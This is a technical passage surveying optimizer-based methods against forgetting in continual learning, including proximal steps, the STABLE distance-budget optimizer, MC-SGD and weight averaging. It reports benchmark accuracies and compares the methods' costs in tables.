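A proximal step limits movement within a single update. It chooses the new weights by minimizing the loss plus ‖θ − θ_k‖²/(2η), where θ_k are the current weights and η is the step size. On a quadratic loss, it multiplies the displacement from the minimum along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue λ by 1/(1 + ηλ). For positive λ, this factor is between 0 and 1 at any step size, so the weights never cross the minimum. If overshoot causes the gap, proximal steps should reduce it.

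Hess and colleagues cite layerwise proximal replay, a 2024 method by Yoo and colleagues that draws on this idea. It improved the performance of several replay methods on streaming data. This supports changing the optimizer, but better performance alone does not show that the networks avoided a temporary drop.

*STABLE*, from November 2026, limits the distance moved over a whole task. Let θ* be the weights at the last task switch. The optimizer adds a pull towards θ* to the gradient and then takes an Adam step with

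g + 2κ(θ − θ*)

During training, the strength κ rises when the distance from θ* is more than 5% above a set budget, decays when the distance is more than 5% below it, and otherwise stays the same. The optimizer estimates the budget from the size of its updates near the end of the first task and needs no old data.

The main experiments used a pretrained vision transformer with frozen weights and trained only LoRA matrices, on two new classes at a time. The table gives the final accuracy over all classes, in percent.

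| Dataset | Tasks | Adam | STABLE | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-R | 100 | 0.66 | 73.12 | 79.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 50 | 1.30 | 88.77 | 92.32 |
| ImageNet-A | 50 | 1.25 | 62.34 | 72.68 |

Plain Adam is a weak baseline here because nothing protects the old tasks. When both optimizers used replay, final accuracy on ImageNet-R was 62.94% with Adam and 75.79% with STABLE. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, STABLE used a batch size of 24 and Adam used 128. Both used 128 on CIFAR-100, so batch size cannot explain the difference there.

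Simpler changes worked less well. Clearing Adam's stored averages at every switch gave only 0.77% on ImageNet-R. A pull of constant strength reached 56.38% on ImageNet-A at the best of six settings, but 38.84% on ImageNet-R with the same setting. A hard limit, which moved the weights back whenever they went too far, reached at most 54.61% on ImageNet-A.

*STABLE* reports accuracy after complete tasks, not the lowest accuracy during training. At the three switches it examines closely, the distance rose above the budget before the stronger pull brought the weights back. Accuracy may still drop briefly in this early period.

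Distance is also a poor measure of how much a change in the weights raises the old loss. In the two-weight example, the joint solution is 1 away from the start, in a direction that keeps the old loss at zero, while the harmful movement in x is only 0.05. Any hard limit between 0.05 and 1 would rule out the joint solution but allow the harmful movement. Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that the joint solution could be further from the old one than a solution that forgot the old task. A distance limit is therefore best suited to pretrained networks that need only small changes.

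### Building the straight path into the loss

Mirzadeh and colleagues used their finding about straight paths to design a training method, Mode Connectivity SGD (MC-SGD). Let ŵ₁ be the solution for task 1 and ŵ₂ the result of training further on task 2 alone. MC-SGD looks for weights w that minimize

∫₀¹ [ L₁(ŵ₁ + α(w − ŵ₁)) + L₂(ŵ₂ + α(w − ŵ₂)) ] dα

The first term penalizes high task 1 loss on the line from ŵ₁ to w, and the second penalizes high task 2 loss on the line from ŵ₂ to w. In practice, five evenly spaced values of α were enough to approximate the integral, and L₁ was estimated from a small memory of old examples. For later tasks, the latest combined solution replaces ŵ₁.

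MC-SGD cannot start from ŵ₁ alone. It must first train on the new task to obtain ŵ₂, a network that usually forgets the old task. It therefore uses information that is unavailable to ordinary SGD when new data arrive.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested MC-SGD on sequences of 20 tasks, storing one example per class per task. Its final average accuracy was 82.3% on rotated MNIST and 63.3% on CIFAR-100. Replay with the same amount of memory reached 69.2% and 46.9%, and joint training reached 89.8% and 68.8%. The loss was nearly flat along the lines from earlier solutions to the MC-SGD solutions.

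MC-SGD may still have the same weakness as replay on its first step. If the search for w starts at ŵ₁, every point on the first line is ŵ₁ itself, where the gradient of the old loss is close to zero. The reported accuracies were measured after each task, so they do not show whether accuracy dropped temporarily after that step.

### Averaging weights

Stochastic weight averaging uses the average of the weights an optimizer visits instead of the latest weights. The averaged network can have low loss even while the optimizer is at high loss. In the earlier valley example, with loss e^(−x)y² and a step size of 1, the loss reached 1.04 at step 3. Averaging the weights from steps 0 to 3 gives a loss of 0.035 because the swings in y largely cancel.

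Averaging helps less when the weights drift in one direction. In the example with old and new losses, x stays negative until it returns to zero, so its average is negative too. Comparing the averaged network with the latest one during a stability gap could therefore help distinguish oscillation from drift. Averaging does not change the trajectory unless the optimizer continues from the averaged weights.

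Lin, Chu and Lai (2021), in *Towards Better Plasticity-Stability Trade-off in Incremental Learning*, average just two networks, after training. Both start from the old solution and train on the new task. One may change its weights only in directions that old features do not use, which protects the old tasks. The other trains freely, apart from a penalty for changing its features. On task t, the final network is

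((t − 1)/t) · θ_protected + (1/t) · θ_free

For two tasks with solutions a distance D apart, averaging the solutions gives their midpoint. If the loss is approximately quadratic and no curvature exceeds λ, averaging raises the sum of the two task losses by at most λD²/4. Lin and colleagues therefore try to keep the networks close together. They report 79.79% accuracy on CIFAR-100 divided into ten tasks, an improvement of 6.02 percentage points.

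Averaging the endpoints does not stop either network from passing through high loss during training. Users would not notice the resulting drop in performance if the old network stayed in service until the average was ready. Waiting to deploy the new network would also hide the drop in ordinary joint training, but it would not save the computation spent on relearning.

### Costs and effects during training

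The methods differ in what they require and in whether anyone has measured their effect on the temporary drop.

| Method | Effect on old tasks during training | Extra storage | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-GEM's projection on the joint loss | Almost none | None beyond replay | Very little |
| GEM's projection on the joint loss | Slight gain on one benchmark, severe harm on others | A gradient for each old task | About four times the training time of replay |
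| SGM | Much smaller average shortfall | Old images and LoRA matrices | Little per update, and fewer updates needed |
| Loss smoothing | Smaller drop in accuracy curves | Old data or stored targets | Old examples in early updates |
| STABLE | Only accuracy after tasks reported | One copy of the trainable weights | Distance from the old weights at each step |
| MC-SGD | Only accuracy after tasks reported | Two earlier solutions and old examples | A separate run on the new task, then several losses per update |
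| Averaging two endpoints | Does not control the drop | A second network and statistics of old features | Two networks to train |

When Hess and colleagues timed training on CIFAR-100, it took 59 seconds with replay, 62 with A-GEM's projection and 252 with GEM's. A-GEM added little time because replay already computes the gradient on old tasks.

Changing the optimizer can also slow the learning of new data, which is a less visible drawback. In the experiments on altered versions of CIFAR-10, smoothing the loss throughout each task clearly reduced accuracy on the new task. Tight distance limits have a similar disadvantage because they leave the network less room to adapt. SGM avoided this trade-off in Harun and Kanan's experiments, learning the new classes with fewer updates than ordinary replay and keeping higher accuracy on the old ones.
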